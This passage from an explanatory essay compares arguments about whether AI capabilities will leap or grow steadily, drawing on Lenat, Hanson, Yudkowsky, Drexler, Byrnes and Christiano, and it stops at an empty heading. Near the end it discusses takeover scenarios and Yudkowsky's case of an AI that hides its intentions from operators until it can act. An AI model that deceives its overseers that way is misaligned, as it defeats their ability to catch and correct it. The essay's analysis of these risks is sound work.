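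In 1989 Lenat half-jokingly predicted that the crossover would come on 1 September 1994, but it had not happened by that date. By 1989 he also expected Cyc to need far more than a million entries. It already had half a million, and he planned for a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. The entries may not have been the same size as those in the earlier estimate, but he had clearly raised the target.

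### How sharp the crossover would be

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected each threshold to bring "a qualitative change in emergent intelligence", even though accumulating knowledge seems a gradual process. Whether the crossover would produce a leap depends on how strongly existing knowledge speeds up learning.

Suppose a team types 100,000 facts a year into a system. After ten years, the system holds a million facts and can read as fast as the team can type. If its reading speed is proportional to what it knows, its knowledge now grows by 10 percent a year. After another ten years, it holds about 2.6 million facts, compared with 2 million if the team had kept typing, a difference that few people would call a leap.

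But new facts may also combine with old ones. Lenat and Feigenbaum note that a million entries allow a trillion simple inferences about pairs of entries. If reading speed rises with the number of pairs, and so with the square of the number of facts, then *t* years after the crossover the system holds

1 million / (1 − *t*/10)

facts. It has 10 million after nine years and a billion less than twelve months later. By this formula its knowledge would become infinite in the tenth year, but in practice it would run out of things to read first. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the reading curve dropping to zero at the limit of human knowledge, and said that only experiment could show whether discovery would speed up or slow down beyond it.

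Language models have since acquired very broad knowledge from text without a hand-built foundation. Lenat and Feigenbaum had said that learning could not get a system to the point where reading became efficient, and they listed "if only our neural net were big enough" among researchers' wishful thoughts. They were right that broad knowledge makes a system much less brittle, but wrong that building the foundation by hand was the only practical way to provide it.

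### The same premise without a leap

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, Hanson defended the project. He found Lenat's explanation of EURISKO plausible. On this view, researchers overrate architecture, the overall design of a system, and AI progress is slow mainly because systems lack content. Hanson took this as a reason to expect no sudden leap. If a system's power comes from millions of pieces of knowledge, a clever redesign can't add much, and somebody still has to collect that knowledge.

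Hanson did not reject the idea of a crossover, and he agreed that a system with enough content might learn by reading and asking questions. But he thought Cyc still had so little common sense that human-level AI was not close. He and Lenat differ most over how much knowledge in one area helps with learning in another. If knowing about medicine makes it easier to learn about war, growth in one area spreads to the rest, but if it mostly helps with learning more medicine, capability grows through many small, separate improvements.

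Robin Hanson's view of the brain supports the idea that AI would improve through separate, gradual advances. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he describes the brain as many modules with different structures, several of which may work on a single task. The more modules there are, the less it helps to improve any one of them. If a task divides its time equally among 100 modules, making one of them twice as fast shortens the task by half a percent. Hanson sees the same pattern in other complex systems, which usually improve through many small changes.

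His evidence about the brain is mostly this comparison with other complex systems. Language models match this view poorly in one respect, because training a single network on more text improves its translation, programming and arithmetic together.

### Minsky's society of mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky develops a modular picture of the mind in much more detail. He describes the mind as a very large number of small processes, which he calls agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, an agent called Builder calls on others to choose a place to start, add a block, and decide when the tower is tall enough. The agent that adds a block in turn calls on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Builder cannot pick up a block itself and only switches on the right agents in the right order.

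One part of Minsky's book suggests how a small addition could have a large effect, though he did not offer it as a theory of sudden leaps. Young children usually say that pouring water into a taller, thinner glass makes more of it, but a few years later they say that the amount stays the same. Minsky, following his colleague Seymour Papert, suggests that growing up often means acquiring new managers for skills one already has. The younger child could already compare heights and widths and remember that nobody had added any water, but lacked an agent to decide which of these to rely on. If AI systems develop in this way, adding a good coordinator could suddenly make many older components much more useful.

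### Drexler's AI services

In the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could come from a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a particular task for someone, such as translating a document or testing a program. The collection becomes comprehensive once it can do nearly any task, including developing new services. A client who wants something new describes it, and existing services interpret the request, suggest a design, build it and test it.

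In Drexler's model, no single program has to do everything. A superhuman translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. Programs don't have to rewrite themselves either. Some services help with AI research, which produces better components, and developers use those components to build better research services. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people for some time, but he thought automation would greatly speed up testing them and combining them with everything else. He warned that AI capabilities might advance surprisingly fast as a result. Because the automation happens bit by bit, his model suggests a steep curve more than a break in the trend.

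Critics doubted that separate services could keep up with a single general system. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and a general system to overtake them later. Shah argued that deep learning usually works better when developers train one system to do a whole job than when they assemble a system from parts. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more. He compared Shah and the other critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalist firms to merge into a few giants.

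Four years later, Matthew Barnett (2023) wrote in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to mean that each task would get its own model, trained from scratch. His correction brings Drexler's model closer to the view of Lenat and Feigenbaum, who thought specialised systems could work together only if they shared a great deal of common knowledge.

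Drexler has kept the main idea. His 2023 update of *Reframing Superintelligence* presents it as an addition to older worries about powerful agents, and accepts that dangerous agents could emerge quite easily in a world full of AI services. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he writes that AI-driven research has put the world in the early stages of "systemic recursive improvement". An older example he gives is software such as Theano, which automated the work of deriving the formulas for adjusting a neural network's numbers during training. Researchers had done this by hand for each new type of network, and automating it let many more people design networks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on two years of articles, sums up his position as "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". Owen Cotton-Barratt's guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026) credits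 him with showing why AI that speeds up AI research is more or less inevitable, while an AI that improves itself is much less so.

### The last missing part

Steady accumulation can still produce a jump if a task needs several components and fails until the last one exists. Lenat and Feigenbaum give an example from factories. A program that schedules machines might record only whether each machine is free. If somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, a person can see that it will still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program cannot infer this, and a program for ordering materials or planning repairs will have gaps of its own. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought nobody had managed to combine hundreds of expert systems into something greater because each lacked the common sense that would have connected it to the others. In their view,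 adding that common sense would have made all the systems more useful together.

A calculation shows how large such a jump could be. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and developers automate one step a year. Each automated step takes 36 seconds, a hundredth of the time.

| Steps automated | Time for the job | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 1 time |
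| 5 | 5.05 hours | 2 times |
| 8 | 2.08 hours | 4.8 times |
| 9 | 1.09 hours | 9.2 times |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 100 times |

Developers make the same amount of progress every year, but the last year's progress speeds up the job almost elevenfold. The job no longer has to wait for a person, so the owner can also run thousands of copies overnight. This is Amdahl's law again, with the slow part of the job gone. Hanson gets such a different result because he has in mind modules that all work already, so improving one makes little difference, while in this example one module doesn't work at all.

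A real jump would probably be smaller than the one in the table. Developers tend to automate the easy steps first, and the last step may take many years or need a new idea, in which case accumulation would not have been enough. Developers may also automate the last step in stages, with a person checking every result at first and then only the doubtful ones.

### Reliability over many steps

Another kind of jump comes from small improvements in reliability. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is about 82 percent. A company that would not give important work to the first system might well give it to the second.

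| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 690 steps |

Adding one specialised system to those already accumulated could sharply raise reliability. For example, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. If it gained a checker that caught nine out of ten mistakes, never rejected correct work, and sent each mistake it caught back for another try, it would get each step right about 98.9 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right would rise to 80 percent, with no change to the part that does the work.

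Without such an addition, the rise is fast but not abrupt. If the error rate starts at 10 percent and halves every year, success on the 20-step task goes from 12 percent to 36, 60 and then 78 over three years. The last column of the table rises even more steadily, because each tenfold cut in errors makes the manageable task about ten times longer. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them makes the task fail. A system that repeats the same mistake, or that can notice and repair its mistakes, will behave differently.

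### Whether stored facts can generate new ones

The main objection to the whole approach is that a collection of facts does not include the ability that produced them. When Hanson asked Yudkowsky in 2008 why Lenat's theory was wrong, Yudkowsky answered with a list of his own earlier essays. One of them, *Artificial Addition* (2007), imagines people who do not understand arithmetic and try to build adding machines by storing one sum at a time. They would need a million entries to add any two numbers below 1,000, and 100 million for numbers below 10,000. A child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying, which none of the stored sums contains, can add numbers of any length.

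Hanson doubted that Lenat's group would disagree with any of this. Lenat's idea of knowledge had always included methods as well as facts, so the rule for carrying would be another entry. The group also meant to type in entries only until the system knew enough to learn by itself. Hanson added that a better architecture would still need content, and he expected serious AI projects to import what Cyc had collected.

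His answer is convincing for methods that people can describe, such as carrying in arithmetic or PUFF's rules about lungs, but much weaker for abilities they cannot explain. Nobody can write down how they recognise a friend's face or how a useful analogy occurs to them, and Lenat and Feigenbaum listed perception and movement among the tasks for which their principles might not work. Hanson also expected AIs to use Cyc's carefully organised entries well before they could use ordinary writing. Yudkowsky was unwilling to assume this, and the developers of language models trained them directly on ordinary writing.

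## The case that a leap requires a new insight

Max More objected that a fast dog still cannot play chess, and he thought faster thinking would make no major difference "without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence". He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, so the need for new ideas made him doubt that a leap was coming. Yudkowsky also thought ideas mattered most, but he expected a few large ones to produce most of the progress abruptly.

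### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

In September 1998, Yudkowsky described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins and, in a reply to Hanson, summed up the idea behind each one.

| Big win | The idea |
|---|---|
| HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program | Use many small procedures that respond to shared data and change it, in place of a fixed hierarchy |
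| David Marr's theory of vision | Extract simple features from the pixels, then build complex features out of simple ones |
| Neural networks | Let many small trainable elements catch a pattern, so that nobody has to program it |
| Copycat, a program that finds analogies | Build an analogy from many small links, and let links between concepts hold it together |
| EURISKO | Rules of thumb that work in any field can also improve rules of thumb |

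He allowed for slow improvement in fields such as voice recognition, where the principles were right and only computing power was missing. He saw "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" everywhere else, and he expected a self-improving AI to advance that way too.

Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems, so Yudkowsky was right to count them as a big win. But the idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it produced no leap. A good idea may not become useful until much later, when the necessary computing power, data and supporting techniques are available.

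### Whether the big ideas would fit on a page

Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is far from true, he concluded that AI depends on many little insights, which people pick up over years of reading and practice. He added that Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, believed researchers had already found most of the big wins.

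Yudkowsky answered that evening with the example of general relativity. Its central idea can be stated in two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time and not a force, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through four dimensions. Understanding those sentences takes years. Yudkowsky regarded the theory as one big insight in science, which is made up of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones. He thought Lenat was simply wrong, having succeeded with one big insight and then failed with Cyc when he tried to use many smaller ones.

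The reply defeats the one-page test, because an idea can be short to write down and still be hard to use. But it also supports much of Hanson's position, because the two sentences are useful almost only to someone who already knows the physics and mathematics. If AI resembles physics in this respect, a big insight could produce a leap only in a field that had already accumulated the small ones.

They also disagreed about what human history shows. Hanson saw sudden changes in growth rates but none in levels, pointing out that the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky thought population was the wrong thing to count, because evolution had sharply raised intelligence, which then sped up the growth of culture and population. People could not use their new intelligence to redesign their brains, so it did not keep rising in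 the same way. An AI might be able to redesign itself, and whether that would make its progress explosive is a question about self-improvement loops.

### How large the missing insights are

Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed their disagreement by 2011, when Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics.

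He then said that a local takeover would require a research team to find a powerful insight and build an AI around it. This AI would have to be better at finding further insights than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results. It would rebuild itself around each new discovery until it learned so well that it went from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson did not count the speed of silicon or the ease of editing software as relevant insights, because every competing team would have those advantages too.

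In their debate at Jane Street that year, Hanson and Yudkowsky put rough numbers on their views. Yudkowsky had looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and compared what researchers understood with what they did not. He guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's mathematical account of cause and effect, though he called this one of his less easily quantified judgements. He also thought one or two such insights might be enough to put an AI ahead of everyone else.

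Hanson compared a mind to New York. Planners could easily design a city with better streets, subways and pipes, but if they built it in the desert, few people would move there. New York's advantage is the millions of people already there doing specific things. He thought the same was true of a mind, and that one insight could not make up for starting with nothing.

The comparison works less well for AI than for cities, because knowledge is much easier to copy than people are. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to take much of its content from the internet, as language models now do, so a new design doesn't have to start from nothing.

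### Yudkowsky's reasons and Hanson's replies

Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking powerful insights remain undiscovered. Two compare people with chimpanzees and need a longer discussion. The other four concern human intelligence and how people do research.

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that something general lies behind intelligence. Hanson suggests instead that clever people may tend to have children with one another, that one ability may help with another, or that brains may differ in some overall chemical resource. He sees little reason to think that people with high IQs have a special architecture. Yudkowsky said in the debate that all healthy people have the same complex machinery in their brains, which supports Hanson's view. Differences in IQ could still mean that small adjustments to one design improve many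 abilities at once.

Human reasoning also fails in many specific ways. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Wason selection task, in which people see one side of several cards and have to test a rule, such as "every even-numbered card has a vowel on its back." They should turn over every card showing an even number or a consonant, but most people choose wrongly. Yudkowsky argues that if brains are this badly designed, a better design should be possible. Hanson replies that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much these errors hurt people in ordinary life. He adds that cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable without any new architecture.

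Yudkowsky's third example is science, a way of thinking that brought progress in many fields. Hanson answers that science needed enough people in communication, that earlier attempts had probably been too small, and that nobody's brain had to change. That seems right but only partly answers Yudkowsky, because if a better method can achieve so much with the same brains, general insights can be powerful even when they are not about brain design. Science is a poor model for a sudden leap, though, because it took generations to spread.

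Finally, Yudkowsky noted that researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson thought the preferences of this small community were weak evidence that architecture brings large gains, since the vast majority of AI researchers collected small insights. He also thought universities discouraged large team projects that would integrate a lot of content, because small changes to a big project are hard to publish.

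### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most important evidence is the difference between people and chimpanzees. By his figures, the two lineages separated about five million years ago and still share 95 percent of their DNA. Their brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in people. Yet people have completely outcompeted chimpanzees, and their advantage extends to every branch of science.

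Yudkowsky argues that five million years was too short for complex new machinery to evolve, because evolution has to add one useful piece at a time. Suppose a mechanism needs ten new genes and half the population has each of them. The chance that one individual has all ten is ½ to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent, so natural selection rarely acts on the whole mechanism. The difference between the species must therefore come from a fairly small change, and a change of similar size to an AI might have a similarly large effect.

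Hanson attributes the difference to culture. Language let people pass on ideas precisely, and they had more use for ideas than chimpanzees did because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. He thinks knowledge accumulates only once culture passes a threshold. Before that, each generation loses most of what the last one learned, and culture brings only minor benefits. A small biological change could push a species over that threshold without making any individual much better at thinking.

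He also argues that chimpanzees have no place in the human economy mainly because, like most animals people have failed to domesticate, they won't take orders. This explains why nobody employs them as assistants, but not why none of them makes discoveries. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi had unusual access to human culture and was remarkable for an ape, but he did not become a scientist. Kanzi's case suggests that even if culture is necessary for science, a brain also has to be able to use it.

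AI Impacts objects instead that evolution selected animals for short-term survival and prosperity, not scientific ability, and that it is unclear that people are disproportionately better at surviving and prospering than earlier hominids were. A breeder who had selected for human-like abilities from the start could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than people at human tasks. On this view, the jump in the record appeared because evolution had not been selecting for the intermediate stages.

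AI developers select for useful abilities, so they should usually come across the intermediate stages of general intelligence if they are measuring the right thing. They train models to predict text and to solve problems whose answers they can check. If general intelligence depends on an ability that neither kind of training rewards much, developers could miss it for years and then produce it by accident, much as evolution did.

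### The one-algorithm argument

If a technology is simple, people may discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step may be a huge advance. AI Impacts calls this idea, applied to intelligence, the "one algorithm" argument. Its supporters point out that human intelligence evolved relatively quickly. Some also think that the mental moves a person needs to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires.

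Yudkowsky's version starts from the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. He believed that at least 90 percent of it was junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. He concluded that the brain's design is simpler than Windows Vista, Microsoft's 2007 operating system. Hanson objected that a human head contains millions of algorithms. Both could be right, because the genome limits only what people inherit, and a simple learning method can produce any number of routines. In neural networks, for example, a fairly short training program already produces an enormous collection of numbers.

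The argument implies a leap only if nobody has found the algorithm yet. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may already be that algorithm. If so, developers mainly need more hardware and adjustment. AI Impacts says people would traditionally expect continuous progress in this case, though some argue for a jump here too.

AI Impacts also doubts that simplicity would make a leap likely. People have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities are rare. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause discontinuities that earlier surveys had missed.

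### The missing gear

A small addition might also cause a leap if nothing works well without it. The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes such a "missing gear" from a "secret sauce", which is a major conceptual breakthrough. A missing gear can be minor, like the last step to be automated in a long job. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence may be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". At Jane Street he compared it to his phone number, which does not reach him if only 90 percent of it is dialled correctly.

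Variation among people is one piece of evidence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer quoted in the wiki entry, argues that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been built very much like a typical professor's. If a few small differences made him so much more capable, a small project that is lucky or slightly more talented than its rivals might find equivalent adjustments to an AI.

Evolution doesn't easily support the idea of a missing gear, as Yudkowsky himself has noted. Every ancestor of a living animal had a brain that worked, so evolution cannot have built a nearly complete machine that did nothing until the last part arrived. But engineers who copy a brain may still face this problem. One commenter on a later essay gives the example of a modern steam engine, which developed step by step from cruder engines that all worked. Somebody who copies its parts one at a time may have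 nothing that works until the final part is in place.

Hanson accepted one case of this kind, whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a human brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer. Even an almost correct model would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as the person. If there were a hardware overhang, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely because he expected computing to be the last necessary technology to be ready.

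AI Impacts offers an economic reason to doubt that a threshold would cause a leap. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, and current guns reach 100. Manufacturers know what the faster gun would be worth, so they will accept much higher costs to build it. When they succeed, speed jumps, but value for money may hardly change. This argument works for thresholds that people can foresee, but nobody would know how much to spend on an unknown missing gear or where to look for it.

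### Steven Byrnes and brain-like AI

The fullest recent argument that an undiscovered method will cause a leap is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

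Byrnes bases his case on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random and has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. None has led to a simulation that does anything impressive, so Byrnes concludes that nobody has yet found the cortex's learning method. With the same basic brain design, people have developed farming, computers and rockets, though it did not evolve for any of them.

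Byrnes expects an AI built on this method to learn a new job as a person does, without a research project to adapt it. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. He expects zero to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. A leap on this scale would not require the AI to improve itself.

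Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of the new method would come first. He thought its developers would probably combine it with language models and run it on a very large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt pointed out that a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of today's language models, but they took many years of research to develop.

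Byrnes agrees that the method will work badly before it works well. But he thinks it will seem irrelevant until it is almost finished, because language models will already be able to do everything it can. He also doubts that it would combine well with them. Language models learn largely by imitation, and he thinks a person who automatically repeated what others said in each situation would learn less. He compares the method to Go programs that started from scratch and overtook earlier programs that were already close to strong human players. Greenblatt replied that, by this comparison, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method appeared.

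Greenblatt is more convincing about the speed of development, because Byrnes gives no strong reason why the second half of the work should be so much shorter than the first. But if the new method does prove hard to combine with language models, the public may get little warning, since few people would pay attention to a system that performed worse than the ones they already had.

Readers also questioned whether the cortex holds a secret. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, match its performance without substantially exceeding it. They took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that these designs may all share a limitation because they take the same general approach. A reader who had modelled other parts of the brain thought the cortex might do roughly what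 a transformer does, in which case language models would need additions rather than a replacement.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why nobody has found the method despite the enormous rewards. This conjecture about prime numbers was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expected language models to aid the search for a new method much as Google or a programming library would. If they can do far more of the research than that, the search could be much shorter.

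### What language models may lack

Other researchers agree that AI needs new ideas but don't expect such an extreme leap. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2012 to 2020 were an age of research and the next five were an age of scaling. He thought AI was returning to research, this time with very large computers. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, so a model can score well on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

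Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models lack an adequate model of the physical world and a good way to plan. He favours systems that learn to predict the important features of what happens next rather than every word or pixel. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but will not be a language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

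François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids, infers the rule that changes one into another, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly on them for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored about 76 percent, and Chollet accepted this as a real advance in handling unfamiliar tasks. He has since released harder versions of the puzzles.

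The o3 result supports part of Chollet's case, because training language models to reason solved his puzzles after making them bigger had not. But the new training built on language models rather than replacing them. The result is much weaker evidence against LeCun, since a system can excel at grid puzzles and still learn slowly from the physical world.

### When a needed insight would cause a leap

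Even if AI needs a new insight, that insight may not cause a leap. Suppose the best language model scores 60 on some test and gains 2 points a year, while a new method starts at 40 and gains 10. The new method overtakes the old one after two and a half years, at a score of 65. The best available score then rises five times as fast as before, but it never jumps. Now suppose instead that the new method does nothing useful until its last part is in place, then scores 100 while the old method is still at 60. The best score jumps by 40 points, which would have taken the old method 20 years to gain.

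*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes two situations in which technologies advance abruptly. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, don't work at all until every part is ready. Others attract so little effort that one small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with aircraft. AI as a whole attracts enormous effort, but Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while bigger language models keep improving. A small group working on a different method could then make rapid breakthroughs, as the Wright brothers did.

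Alexander himself expects smoother progress. He argues that new methods have usually allowed scaling to continue after an old method stopped benefiting from it. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes at about the old rate.

He also doesn't think the need for a new method puts AGI far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, he gives a 25 percent chance within five years. These are rough guesses, since each rests on a single interval, but they show how a necessary breakthrough could still come soon.

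One part of Alexander's argument makes a leap more likely than he suggests. He says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. The clusters they built are now a hardware overhang for any company willing to bet on a new method, so abilities that took five years to emerge with the transformer might appear within months.

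## The case that progress is steady and there is no leap to explain

Someone can expect AI to transform the world and still doubt that its capabilities will leap. Hanson thinks superintelligent machines will exist one day, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes seriously a future in which AI makes the world economy double within a year. Both expect each system to be only somewhat better than the one before it. If they are right, no single advance needs a special cause.

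### Hanson's five reasons

After the Jane Street debate, Hanson listed five reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky* for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds are rare.

He starts with research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Broadly useful ideas are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so an idea that improved all of it would be about as broad as an idea can get. Small improvements also come from many users and builders, which favours a whole industry over one team.

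His next reason builds on his point that past upheavals changed growth rates rather than levels. He infers that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each worked by helping innovations spread further and faster, and that anything new in the human brain must mainly have done the same.

He also cites lore among older AI researchers that new architectures nearly always turn out to be rearrangements of old ones. He adds Lenat's verdict that EURISKO mainly lacked knowledge.

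Finally, Hanson claims that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He credits new architecture with only a little of the recent success at the time. He cites Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig's point that large amounts of data work better than elegant theories.

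The claim about hardware has held up well in one way, since deep learning revived a decades-old idea with far more computing power. But Hanson also credited recent successes to better ways of combining many small contributions, and since then single trained networks have replaced many systems that people assembled from parts. Cheap hardware doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. If an old method does nothing useful below a certain amount of compute, a steady fall in prices will make it start working quite suddenly. The lore about rearrangements is weaker still, because the transformer changed the field and was largely a rearrangement of parts that researchers already had.

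A commenter on Hanson's post raised a different problem. If the first machine to surpass the best human researcher found ten or a hundred times as many insights a week, its owners could pull far ahead even if each insight were small. Hanson had said that all the competing teams would share the advantages of silicon, which is a fair answer as long as the others are close behind.

Hanson set no explicit test, but his statement of the key issue implies that his view would be wrong if a single team found a design that let its AI make further discoveries faster than all the other teams combined.

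### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano's argument depends more on what people will pay for than on how ideas work. He made it in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated at length in 2021. He reasons that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will be able to build a very powerful one, and that system will already be worth a great deal. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much to train one that could only transform the world. The earlier investor would collect six months of enormous profits.

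He turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the dispute, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Annual growth would therefore rise from roughly 3 percent to an average of 19 percent over four years before it reached 100 percent. People call this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

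In the 2021 discussion, Christiano described how AI could overtake people without a break in the trend. Total output is the human contribution plus the AI contribution, and the AI contribution grows faster. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress every year, while AI systems start at 1 unit a year and double their output annually.

| Year | AI contribution | Total | Rise on the year before |
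|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 4% |
| 5 | 32 | 132 | 14% |
| 7 | 128 | 228 | 39% |
| 9 | 512 | 612 | 72% |

AI passes the human contribution during the seventh year, and nothing special happens to the total at that point. Christiano guessed that the impact of AI systems would be doubling about once a year around the crossover, rather than every few weeks. He allowed that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

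Christiano also allowed for exceptions. Progress is easier in fields where people have spent little, so a well-funded team can produce a jump in a board game. He expected trillions of dollars of investment to have used up such opportunities by the time anyone approached AGI. He also thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or could not, and then suddenly started. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance overall.

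### The pile and the Flyer

Yudkowsky agrees that a powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started up, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could not quite sustain a chain reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

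The reactor is an example of a smooth cause with an abrupt effect. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. Yudkowsky compares a *k* of 0.999 with a *k* of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 at 0.999 and about 22 billion at 1.001.

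The same arithmetic also gives Christiano some support. Below the threshold, each starting neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone counting neutrons would see the threshold coming. Anyone who measured only useful power would see almost nothing until the pile had crossed it. Yudkowsky applies the comparison to AIs that improve themselves, and he expects the gap between an AI that is mediocre at this and one that is great at it to last a month, or perhaps an hour. Christiano's argument needs that gap to last years, or at least long enough for people to make money from the mediocre version.

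Christiano thinks a sudden leap depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a really big deal. The first atomic bomb could already destroy a city. Codex, a program-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021, was in his view still not useful, and he expected a long series of slightly less bad coding assistants to follow. Coding assistants did improve over many releases, much as he predicted. This is good evidence about products with large markets, where developers have good reason to release early versions, but weaker evidence about an ability that earns nothing until it is complete.

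Yudkowsky also thinks some thresholds lie outside the technology. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its intentions would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but one that could hide all of them might act. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the software is good enough. He therefore expects world output to stay near its old trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules, and he expects that Christiano's four-year doubling will never happen.

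Both men return repeatedly to chimpanzees and humans, a case that Alexander says is awkward for Christiano. Christiano replies, as AI Impacts does, that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one at the start.

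### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

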